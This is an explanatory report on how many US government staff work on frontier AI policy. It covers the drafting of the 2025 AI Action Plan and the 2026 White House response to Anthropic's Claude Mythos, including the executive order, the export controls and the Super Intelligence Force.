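# How many government staff work full-time on frontier AI policy, and what that staffing allows

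## What counts as full-time frontier AI policy staff

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. Since 2023, several governments have set up small teams to test these models, judge what harm they could do and decide on policy towards them. The United States does not publish how many officials do this full-time. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, gave the best-known insider estimate in June 2026, when he said on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that about 20 people were building that year's American regime. Specialist bodies elsewhere range from a few dozen people to somewhat over a hundred. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, says it has over 100 technical staff, according to AI Directory. The European Commission's AI Office, which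 enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has given different totals depending on whom it counts.

These teams are so small that their reported size depends heavily on who is counted. Including budget staff can double the count, and leaving out people on loan from another agency can halve it.

The US staff considered here work in the executive branch: the White House, the departments under the president, and agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), but not Congress or the courts. Dedicated staff work only on frontier AI's risks, testing or policy. Adjacent staff handle frontier AI as one duty among several, or work on the government's own use of AI. Influence doesn't determine which group an official belongs to. When Amazon had concerns about safety at the AI company Anthropic, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI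 testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent is adjacent because he also runs the Treasury.

Some people also work full-time on frontier AI policy for only weeks at a time. In May 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed Washington, Fortune (2026) quoted Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, saying that he and his colleagues were working on a response "almost full-time right now." Anyone counting full-time staff that week could have included Hassett, but would have had to remove him once the emergency passed.

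American officials also work with a legal term, "covered frontier model," that is narrower than the ordinary meaning of frontier AI. Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, which President Trump signed in June 2026, introduced the term. Officials had until August 1 to define it based on a model's cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but could not hack would fall outside such a definition, but officials working on that model's risks would still be frontier AI staff in the ordinary sense.

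### The larger workforce that buys and uses AI

Most federal employees who work on AI are trying to get the government to use it. Each large agency has a chief AI officer for this purpose, and the officers meet in a council. In *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) identified 17 members of the council under President Biden and nine under President Trump. They expect the current officers' standing to depend on whether they get systems into operation. A chief AI officer may know a lot about buying a chatbot for a benefits office but have no role in deciding what to do about a model like Mythos.

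The workforce for AI adoption is far bigger than the frontier one. Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Staff cuts at the tax agency removed 63 employees who had been working on AI, according to a Government Accountability Office finding cited in FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). That loss is three times Ball's estimate for the whole frontier workforce.

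The line between AI adoption staff and frontier policy staff is not always clear, because adoption staff are the obvious people to assign to frontier work when an agency has no frontier specialists. The Treasury had done little on AI policy before Mythos and then took on several frontier duties at once. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide for people thinking of joining, lists the Treasury's AI Transformation Office among the likely players, although that office's formal job is mostly internal adoption.

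### The three tasks

Officials who work on frontier AI assess risks, evaluate models and weigh policy options. These tasks need different kinds of staff, so a team can have enough people for one and be unable to do another.

Assessing risks begins with collecting evidence: intelligence on foreign developers, incident reports, test results, whatever companies will disclose, and the opinion of specialists in fields such as virology or network security. Someone then has to judge who might misuse a model, how much it would help them beyond what they could already do, and how soon. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio, along with a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. A temporary group can meet that deadline, but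 long-term staff are needed to keep the assessment current as companies release new models every few months.

Evaluating models is laboratory work. To test whether a model can break into computer networks, for example, testers build practice networks with known weaknesses, connect the model to the tools a hacker would use, run it many times and record how far it gets. The results are hard to interpret. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, and a success on a practice network may not carry over to one with defenders watching. The work needs software engineers, computing power and experts in the danger being tested. It also needs access to the model, ideally before the public has it, which is why officials put so much weight on testing a model's abilities and safeguards before release (pre-deployment evaluation).

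The US civilian center for this work is in the Commerce Department. It was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and is now called CAISSI. It tests companies' models under voluntary agreements and is nominally also responsible for coordinating federal agencies on AI risks, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Coordination is policy work, and any time spent on it leaves the same small staff less time for testing.

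Weighing options is more like ordinary government work. Someone drafts the alternatives, asks agencies and companies how each would affect them, estimates the cost, and has lawyers check whether the president or an agency has the power to act. The consulting alone can take a lot of work. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. In that time they also had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For the consultation to be useful, each of the six offices needs at least one person who can read a technical draft and object in time. Some agencies with important roles have "only a small handful of FTEs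 on AI (if that)," according to Horizon, which places fellows in federal offices and so has an interest in describing a shortage.

Headcount is the number of people an organization employs. The full-time equivalent (FTE) figure adjusts headcount for part-time work, so two half-time employees count as one FTE. Neither figure measures how much time staff spend on a particular subject, so an official who works full-time but spends one day a week on frontier AI still counts as one FTE.

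### Kinds of post

Career officials are permanent civil servants who stay on when the administration changes. Political appointees can be dismissed at any time by the president or agency head they serve, and usually leave when that person does. Personnel records cover both kinds, but adding up agency lists could count some people twice. Ball, for example, was a senior adviser at the White House science office and also a strategic adviser at the National Science Foundation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026).

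A detailee is an official on loan from one agency to another. The home agency normally keeps the detailee on its books, and the host often leaves that person out of its own count. The same confusion can arise without a formal loan. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently come under an informal arrangement to report to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Those staff could reasonably be counted under either Commerce or the White House.

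Some fellows work in government but are paid by an outside organization, an arrangement that has critics. Many other workers are contractors, employed by companies that sell services to the agency. Brookings found that contractors helped develop about 63% of the 2025 AI uses for which agencies reported who did the development, and 72% of those already in full operation. These figures describe adoption work, but they suggest how much of the government's technical labor is done by people who aren't on the federal payroll.

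A physicist at one of the 17 national laboratories could spend a year testing a model on uranium enrichment and not appear in any count of government AI staff. The Energy Department funds the labs, but other organizations operate them, and they also work for other agencies. Some labs have classified facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so Horizon considers them a plausible place for model evaluations.

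Headcounts usually leave out detailees, fellows on outside pay, contractors and laboratory scientists. Experts who come in only for a crisis would be a separate group. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) treats mobilizing them as a fundamentally different problem from filling permanent posts.

### Why counts disagree

The federal government sorts its jobs into occupational series, such as 1560 for data science, and none of them is for frontier AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which writes the civil service's job rules, considered a series for AI in general and decided against it. A single series was "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions," OPM said in a response quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). That reasoning has some merit, because OPM had found AI work in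 more than 29 series, and putting a health scientist who works with AI in the same series as a software developer would help neither. But as a result, nobody can find the number of full-time frontier AI policy staff by searching the personnel database. An agency may advertise for a machine learning engineer, but OPM guidance gives "IT Specialist, GS-2210" as the official title, the same one it gives for a cloud engineer.

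OPM's rules for identifying AI jobs within the existing series are little help in counting policy staff. *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024) defines AI work as designing and developing systems. This work must fill at least 25% of an employee's time for the job to qualify as an AI position, and a majority of it for "Artificial Intelligence" to appear in the title. On a plain reading, an official who spends the entire week drafting rules for frontier developers does no AI work, because drafting rules is not designing or developing systems. The guidance's closest example to a policy job is an "AI Innovation Leader," who plans an organization's own use of AI.

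A 2020 law required OPM to estimate how many employees each agency had in AI-related positions. The estimate was overdue in early 2024, and that April Hinton wrote that OPM had completed it separately. An estimate on those terms combines adoption staff with everyone else in AI-related positions. A new occupational series for frontier work looks unlikely. In April 2026 OPM listed 115 series for merger or abolition, including zoology, with 33 employees, and bowling equipment repair, with two. *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series* (Hinton, 2026) gives six grounds for listing a series, one of which is having 100 or fewer employees across the government. A frontier AI series with a few dozen employees would meet that test, although growing demand would count in its favor.

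Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered. The NSA does not publish how many people it assigns to a subject, so any public count also leaves out its staff who work on frontier AI policy.

Job advertisements are public, but they are weak evidence of staff numbers because an agency can fail to fill a post or lose the person within months. Brookings found about 1,600 listings since 2016 that mentioned AI, but only 160 since the start of 2025 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise. Hiring plans are even weaker evidence, because their totals depend on which jobs the planner excludes. In 2024 a White House task force reported at least 150 AI hires and forecast more than 500 by the end of fiscal 2025. According to IT Brew (2024), that forecast excluded around 11,500 AI experts whom the Defense Department planned to hire over the same period. Including them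 would raise the forecast to about 12,000.

Totals for whole organizations, by contrast, are too high. The Office of the National Cyber Director has a few dozen staff, but they cover all of cyber policy, and some of them answer phones or manage budgets. Outside guides seldom help. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies* lists leaders, legal powers and budgets for dozens of offices but omits staff numbers, and the leaders it names served under Biden.

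Staff counts also go out of date. By late 2026, departures had left a "void" in White House AI and cyber policy, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, so a count from June no longer described the same group. Repeating a count can also distort it. Ball said that 15 of his 20 people lacked much background in AI, but Richmond (2026), in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, reported "roughly 15 people," leaving out the five who did know the subject.

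### One office, three numbers

Suppose 40 people work each day in an office whose main job is frontier AI. Like most offices, it also does other work.

| Group | People in the office | On the agency's payroll | Dedicated staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testers | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Policy writers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Analysts who split their week between frontier AI and chip exports | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Team that helps the agency use AI | 4 | 4 | 0 |
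| Managers, budget and administrative staff | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Detailees working only on frontier AI | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fellows on outside pay, working only on frontier AI | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contractors who maintain the computers | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | **28** | **18** |

The office has three accurate staff counts. A director who wants to show its strength to a visiting minister says 40. The personnel department counts the 28 people on the payroll. Counting only people whose whole job is frontier AI, including officials on loan and fellows doing an official's work, gives 18. Only 12 people are in both the payroll count and the frontier AI count, so subtracting one published figure from another would give a meaningless result.

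The number falls again if we count only the staff who can do a particular task. If a company offers the office a new model and wants an answer before release, only the seven testers and any detailees with the skill can build and run the tests. The policy writers can't produce the results, though they can do a great deal with them.

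## The White House team that wrote the 2025 AI Action Plan

Weighing policy options takes fewer people than testing models, and the Trump administration's main AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, helps show how few. The White House published it on July 23, 2025, with recommendations ranging from chip exports and power lines to military AI and the testing of frontier models. The same few officials handled all of these subjects, though much of the plan is outside frontier AI policy in the strict sense.

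Dean Ball was the plan's primary staff drafter. He spent about four months at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, working for its director, Michael Kratsios. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI, also worked on the plan with their aides. Sacks promoted it by comparing the moment to the start of the space race (Bailey, 2025, *A Deep Dive Into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*). In an interview just after he left, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, Ball said that "a very small number of people" drove the text, though many others contributed. Much of the public record of the drafting comes from Ball, who thinks well of the plan he helped write.

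### A small office with borrowed staff

Congress created OSTP in 1976 and gives it about $8 million a year. That doesn't pay for many people, so much of the staff formally belongs to another agency, a university or a nonprofit. Ball said getting the job offer was easy compared with finding an administrative way to take the job, which took months. When the arrangement came through, he had a day to pack up at the Mercatus Center, a think tank, and started at the White House the following Monday.

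The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing, gives official figures for the office's size. Ball gave unofficial figures in a Statecraft interview, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*.

| Period | Staff | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | 150 | What former staff told Ball | Statecraft |
| Fiscal 2025 | 24 | FTEs on OSTP's own budget | House Science Committee |
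| Summer 2025 | 25 or 30 | Ball's estimate for when he left | Statecraft |
| Fiscal 2026 | 33 | Estimated FTEs on OSTP's own budget | House Science Committee |

The counts of 24 staff for Trump's OSTP and 150 for Biden's are not directly comparable. The official figures leave out people on other payrolls, but the Biden figure probably includes them. Divided among 150 people, $8 million is only about $53,000 each, before any other expenses.

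None of these figures is a count of AI staff, either. The office also advises on health, the environment and national security, and it does the routine administrative work of a federal agency. In early 2026, two employees worked full-time on public requests for records, and a lawyer spent a good deal of time helping them, according to OSTP's *FY26 Chief FOIA Officers Report* (2026).

### From public comments to a cleared text

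President Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, and OSTP got the lead role within days. OSTP and the National Science Foundation asked the public to submit ideas by March 15, according to the American Institute of Physics. They received more than 10,000 comments. Ball read many of them and found their value very uneven. Some made specific proposals about power for data centers, which helped him learn the subject. Dairy farmers' groups offered a perspective on AI that he had never considered.

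Ball joined in April. Within two or three weeks, he said, the draft was two-thirds to three-quarters of the way to the published version. He worked that fast because he had done most of his research before entering government, and notes he made in February for the public consultation were already close to the draft. The plan therefore drew on more than four months of work. Ball now advises people taking policy jobs to arrive with their ideas formed, because they won't have time to develop new ones.

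Clearance, or getting agencies to approve the text, took the next two and a half months. Usually the White House calls together every agency with a stake in a policy, and they all comment on the draft. Ball thought this would slow the work, bring in unhelpful objections and make leaks more likely, so he sent each agency only the objectives that affected it. Each objective has a paragraph of explanation and a short list of recommended actions. If one action in a list of five named the Energy Department, the department saw all five. Commerce came up so often that it saw nearly the whole plan. Ball told Statecraft that this amounted to 20 or perhaps 40 separate clearance processes running at once.

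White House offices got the full text about a month before publication. Agencies got it only at the last minute and had to approve just their own parts. When two agencies wanted incompatible wording, Ball chose which to use because he held the draft. He also visited agencies before the plan came out to win over their leaders.

Ball used language models for some of the work that junior staff might otherwise have done. He would describe a general idea to a model and ask it to simulate an agency's reaction, such as the objections of a veteran lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission. This replaced some early meetings and prepared him for later ones. He also used models to learn which laws gave an agency the power to act. White House computers don't allow language models, and Ball says no AI system wrote, edited or saw a word of the plan. He thinks AI made the drafting faster, but this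 is only his impression.

He could use such a light procedure because the plan only makes recommendations. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, on data center permits, AI exports and "woke AI" in government. Those orders bind federal agencies and went through the usual process.

The drafters were less well placed to assess risks. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires officials to go through a formal process before asking ten or more members of the public for the same information, so an adviser can't simply send one set of questions to a dozen AI companies. The companies' briefings were often too basic for Ball. Company representatives brought scripts meant for officials with little background, and policy staff grew nervous when he asked the researchers technical questions. He felt he had known more about what was going on inside the labs before he joined the government.

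### What the drafters left out

In June 2026 Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he had wanted to include detailed case studies of how particular industries could adopt AI, but ran out of time. One would have covered hospital record-keeping and how the health department could improve it, and another the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs one of the country's largest health systems and holds huge amounts of data. He dropped a section on agriculture because he had too few proposals he felt sure of. With two more months, he said, he would have tried to make the plan more cohesive, because it reads like three dozen separate objectives.

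The plan also has little on the governance of frontier AI, including how officials should respond when a new model's abilities frighten them. More staff might not have changed that. Ball said the administration wasn't receptive to the subject at the time. He also thought much of it belonged in legislation, and the plan covered only what the executive branch could do alone.

### Handing the work to agencies

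Ball says the plan recommends more than 90 actions, while the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103. Agencies share many of them. If a shared action counts once for every agency involved, the Commerce Department and the bodies within it have more than 40, including those for the government's model-testing center. The Defense Department has about 16, and the Energy Department and the NSF have about a dozen each. OSTP has seven, and it also oversees how the whole plan is carried out, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026).

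Ball left soon after the plan came out. He and his wife were expecting their first child, and he considered himself a better writer than manager. "Writing it was hard enough, but the hard part is the implementation," he told Statecraft. He thought one of the hardest items was getting intelligence agencies to monitor China's leading AI labs and share what they learned. His technical knowledge would have been little help with that, because it takes someone the agency already trusts, who can find out why work has stalled and, as a last resort, involve the president's chief of staff.

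On January 14, 2026, a House subcommittee questioned Kratsios about progress. In his written testimony, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) said the administration had "moved from strategy to execution." Democrats wanted to know who would carry out the plan after the mass firings of 2025. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia asked how the administration could fire technologists and then recruit others for the US Tech Force, a program in which companies such as Oracle and Palantir lend employees to the government. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) reports that Kratsios called the hiring and the firings "separate issues" and praised the private sector's support for the program. He said about 35,000 people had expressed interest in it, according to Scientific American. That figure doesn't show whether agencies had lost people they needed for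 the plan.

Haley Stevens of Michigan said at a hearing that the administration's 2026 budget would cut $325 million and 500 jobs at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has many of Commerce's tasks under the plan (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Kratsios answered that the administration had kept its proposed AI funding steady while cutting elsewhere. Congress did not make the NIST cut. It gave the institute $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, up from $1.16 billion, although about $663 million of the new total was for one-time projects that lawmakers had chosen. Kratsios has also told Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that the testing center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

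### How much agencies have done

Ball estimated in June 2026 that the government had done 30% to 40% of the plan, which he thought was pretty good for 11 months. His estimate includes classified work that the public can't check. The Wilson Center used only public evidence up to August 27 and found that agencies had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. It could not verify the other 33.

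On the strictest count, agencies had finished 7% of the plan. Counting each partly completed recommendation as half done raises the figure to 33%, which is within Ball's range. The match is weaker than it looks, because the weight of one half is arbitrary and the 33 unverified items could range from finished classified projects to work nobody has started.

Agencies did best where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document or opening a program. Commerce set up an AI export program and received 78 applications, but by late August it had not publicly named any priority export packages. The Energy Department chose federal sites for data centers, but none of the centers is complete. OSTP asked the public in September 2025 which regulations were holding AI back, as the plan recommended. But the audit found no sign that OSTP had carried out another of its tasks, which was to create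 a way for companies that make synthetic DNA to warn each other about suspicious customers.

A staff shortage is only one possible explanation for the gaps. The Wilson Center attributes the slow progress on infrastructure to how hard it has become to build in America, and other items depend on money from Congress or agreement from foreign governments. Some big projects moved fast. The Pentagon launched its generative AI platform in December 2025 and had more than 1.5 million users by June, according to GovCIO Media's *One Year Later*.

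Ball thinks career officials and lower-ranking political appointees have followed the plan well. He says senior officials react to events without consulting it, as they did when they restricted foreign access to frontier models in June 2026.

### Whether small teams write better

Ball argues that having few people was an advantage. In his view, Kratsios's OSTP did "considerably more" than Biden's larger one. He told Statecraft that if the office had ten people on biosecurity and ten on biotechnology, they would spend much of their time fighting over who handled which issues. He also thinks that letting every agency comment on everything would have killed some good ideas.

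Some evidence supports him. Six months is quick for a strategy that covers most of the government, and the plan won praise from likely critics, including Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The small team also made use of outside ideas. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, found that the plan included many of the public's recommendations.

Although few people held the draft, agency staff spent months correcting it, and Ball compares their effect to bringing a blurry picture into focus. His comparison with Biden's OSTP is hard to test because the two offices had different jobs. Some critics found the plan thin on implementation. Partnership on AI wrote in *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* that it was unclear how agencies would carry out many of the recommendations. In *The New US AI Action Plan’s Missed Opportunity*, the National Taxpayers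 Union found little detail on how regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules, would work. With more staff or time, the team might have supplied those details.

The plan is good evidence that a few able people can write a national strategy quickly, at least if they arrive with the research done and the strategy isn't binding. Carrying it out requires agency staff to run the programs and enough White House staff to keep pressing them. Ball agreed that OSTP was "going to have to staff up" when his Statecraft interviewer said that more people make implementation easier. The office grew from 24 FTEs to an estimated 33, but the administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would keep it at 33.

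## The White House response to Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026, less than nine months after the AI Action Plan came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company released it only to a select group of companies and organizations. Its abilities frightened officials, and the White House had to deal with a situation the plan had barely covered. Hackers might use a model like it to break into banks, but banks that got it first could find and fix their own weaknesses.

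The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the two sides were fighting in court. The administration had also just lost its main AI adviser, David Sacks, who stepped down in late March, according to Fortune (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response. Before Mythos was released, he and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of AI and tech companies about their models' security. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, he called together the chief executives of the largest banks, according to Horizon. On April 17 he joined a meeting between Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the problem "got elevated to Susie" because everyone was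 complaining. The Pentagon wanted nothing to do with Anthropic, while other departments wanted its models. Settling that disagreement required someone senior to all of them, and more AI specialists at lower levels might not have helped.

### Competing plans and a canceled signing

By early May officials were working on several plans at once. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described a possible executive order under which a group of officials and tech executives would design a way to vet new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but have no power to block it. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cyber policy, was also developing a framework that would have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council,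 made the most demanding proposal, saying on television that companies should release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

The draft order was much milder than that. It asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, but they could refuse. The White House shared it with industry late on Tuesday, May 19, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and invited company leaders to a signing that Thursday.

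The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had phoned the president that morning without telling other officials. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump in the hours before the decision, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters he was worried about losing America's lead over China. One of Axios' sources said the president "just hates regulation." Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies the order would have asked to take part, had favored the plan.

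Trump signed a revised order on June 2. Senior aides had persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework forever, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. The lobbying firm BGR compared the order with the earlier version in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable changes: the review window fell from 90 days to 30, though some in industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary was added to the list of officials to consult.

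### How the June documents divided the work

The order, EO 14409, is mainly about defending computer systems against AI-assisted hacking and getting early access to models. Three days later Trump signed a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, on how the military and intelligence agencies should buy, use and secure AI. The Congressional Research Service lists eight tasks with deadlines in EO 14409. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains 11 more, counted the same way.

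| Deadline | Source | Tasks due | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2 | Order | 5 | Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues directives for civilian networks |
| August 1 | Order | 3 | Treasury, the NSA and CISA create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for early access |
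| September 3 | Memorandum | 4 | The president's science adviser and the budget office plan computing power for national security agencies; the Pentagon updates its rules on autonomous weapons |
| October 3 | Memorandum | 7 | OPM starts a reserve of outside AI experts; the NSA and the director of national intelligence write standard testing methods |

Most of this work went to agencies, whether or not they had the staff for it, but small White House offices had to keep up with much of it. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, leads, reviews or is consulted on eight of the 19 tasks. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has a role in seven. The documents provide no additional staff for either office, and the order relies on money Congress had already provided.

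The order and the memorandum gave Commerce a small role, despite its testing center. The order only requires agencies to consult Commerce about the classified test and the early-access framework, and the memorandum gives it no task. Neither document mentions export controls, which Commerce used ten days after the signing to take the most forceful action of the episode.

### Export controls on a model

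Anthropic had just released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was available to the public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone.

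Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic did not say how long it had to comply. Dean Ball gave the figure of 90 minutes' notice on The Cognitive Revolution.

Anthropic believed that officials had heard about a "jailbreak," a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It said the technique had turned up only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had a commercial reason to minimize the problem. It also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

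Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026), and that the government had evaluated the risk itself. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the testing center elsewhere in Commerce. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but the rules don't require them to sign off on a letter telling one company that it needs a license.

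The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau had advised companies that giving someone remote access to cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

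On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the export controls altogether, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then.

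On the day of the partial exemption, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path. EO 14409 says that its early-access section does not authorize mandatory licensing, but after June, a company deciding whether to volunteer had to consider that Commerce might impose a license some other way.

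### The autumn accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, the White House sought a broader agreement. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk signed a one-page safety accord with no penalties or timeline, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. On September 29, Trump also ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."

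The force in Stan's title is a group that Trump announced on October 4 to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. Its leaders are:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief
- Scott Kupor, the director of OPM

Vance and Bessent also belong to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force answers to Trump and Wiles. All six members already had demanding jobs. At its launch the force had no budget or legal authority of its own, so any staff would presumably have to come from other agencies.

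Ferguson's position is awkward because the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the force has to work with. But he and his colleagues have powers that a small White House office lacks. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and Kupor runs federal hiring policy. Trump also told the force to consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Officials seem to have consulted a much narrower range of people in May.

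Clayton may also let industry leaders create a body to set their own safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body could bring in technical staff without the government having to hire them, but they would work for the industry they were supposed to restrain.

### Who did the work

Horizon's guide and Axios' June account of the White House AI team together list most of the people who mattered in the spring and early summer. The table leaves out the NSA and CISA, which had large operational roles.

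| Office | Officials | Part in the response | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief of staff | Susie Wiles | Met Anthropic; reportedly pushed for a voluntary framework | Runs the White House staff |
| National Cyber Director | Sean Cairncross; Thomas Lind, head of policy | Office reportedly led much of the order's drafting | All federal cyber policy, with a few dozen staff |
| OSTP | Michael Kratsios | Consulted on the classified test; co-leads the computing plan | All science and technology policy |
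| Treasury | Scott Bessent | Dealt with banks and AI companies; pressed for faster action | Runs the Treasury |
| National Economic Council | Kevin Hassett; Ryan Baasch | Hassett promoted a possible order; Baasch carried on the work of Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan | Economic policy; state AI laws |
| National Security Council | Marco Rubio, acting national security adviser | Reviews the joint AI security strategy under the memorandum | Also secretary of state |
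| Vice president | JD Vance | Questioned AI and tech executives in April | All the work of the vice presidency |
| Commerce | Howard Lutnick; Chris Fall | Lutnick signed the export letters; Fall held technical meetings | Lutnick runs the department; Fall heads the testing center |

Of the 11 officials in the table, only Fall clearly has a job devoted entirely to frontier AI. Baasch and Lind worked on it a great deal, but Baasch also handled the campaign to override state AI laws, and Lind covered cyber policy in general. The table omits the aides who wrote drafts and collected comments, because press accounts rarely name them. Some of those aides may have worked only on frontier AI for weeks. The Office of the National Cyber Director, for example, had AI-focused staff, though Horizon reported in June that some had recently left.

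The National Security Council played a surprisingly small role in the order. It normally collects views from across the government and coordinates policy on technologies that involve several departments, but Horizon says the council's cyber staff were not central to the drafting. The order mentions the national security adviser once, as someone CISA should consult about defending civilian networks.

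Several people with experience in AI policy left or prepared to leave during the same months. Sacks moved to an advisory council, and Krishnan planned to go by the end of June. Lind was also leaving, which Axios said would further deplete the administration's technical expertise. These departures contributed to the "void" in AI and cyber policy that The Information described later in the year.

But people can still have influence after they leave the staff. Sacks helped stop the May signing almost two months after he stepped down, and the officials who had spent weeks on the order could not prevent that.

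### Ball's estimate of 20 people

Ball made his estimate during the dispute over Fable. He told The Cognitive Revolution that officials were improvising a system for governing AI from scratch, and that the group building it was "20 people, 15 of whom don't have a ton of context for AI." The figure is Ball's characterization, not an official headcount. Richmond gave readers the same warning but misreported the figure as roughly 15 people in total.

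Ball didn't say which offices he was counting or whether the 20 worked full-time on AI. Moments earlier he had described the decision-makers as high-level officials with "a million things on their plate," so his figure probably includes many people like Bessent and Wiles. If so, the number of White House staff dedicated to AI was well below 20.

The 11 officials in the table, plus a few senior people at the NSA and CISA and some unnamed drafters, would come to about 20. His estimate is therefore plausible as a count of people with real influence over the decisions, but it would be far too low as a count of everyone who contributed. The cyber director's office alone has a few dozen staff, and many White House offices worked on the two documents.

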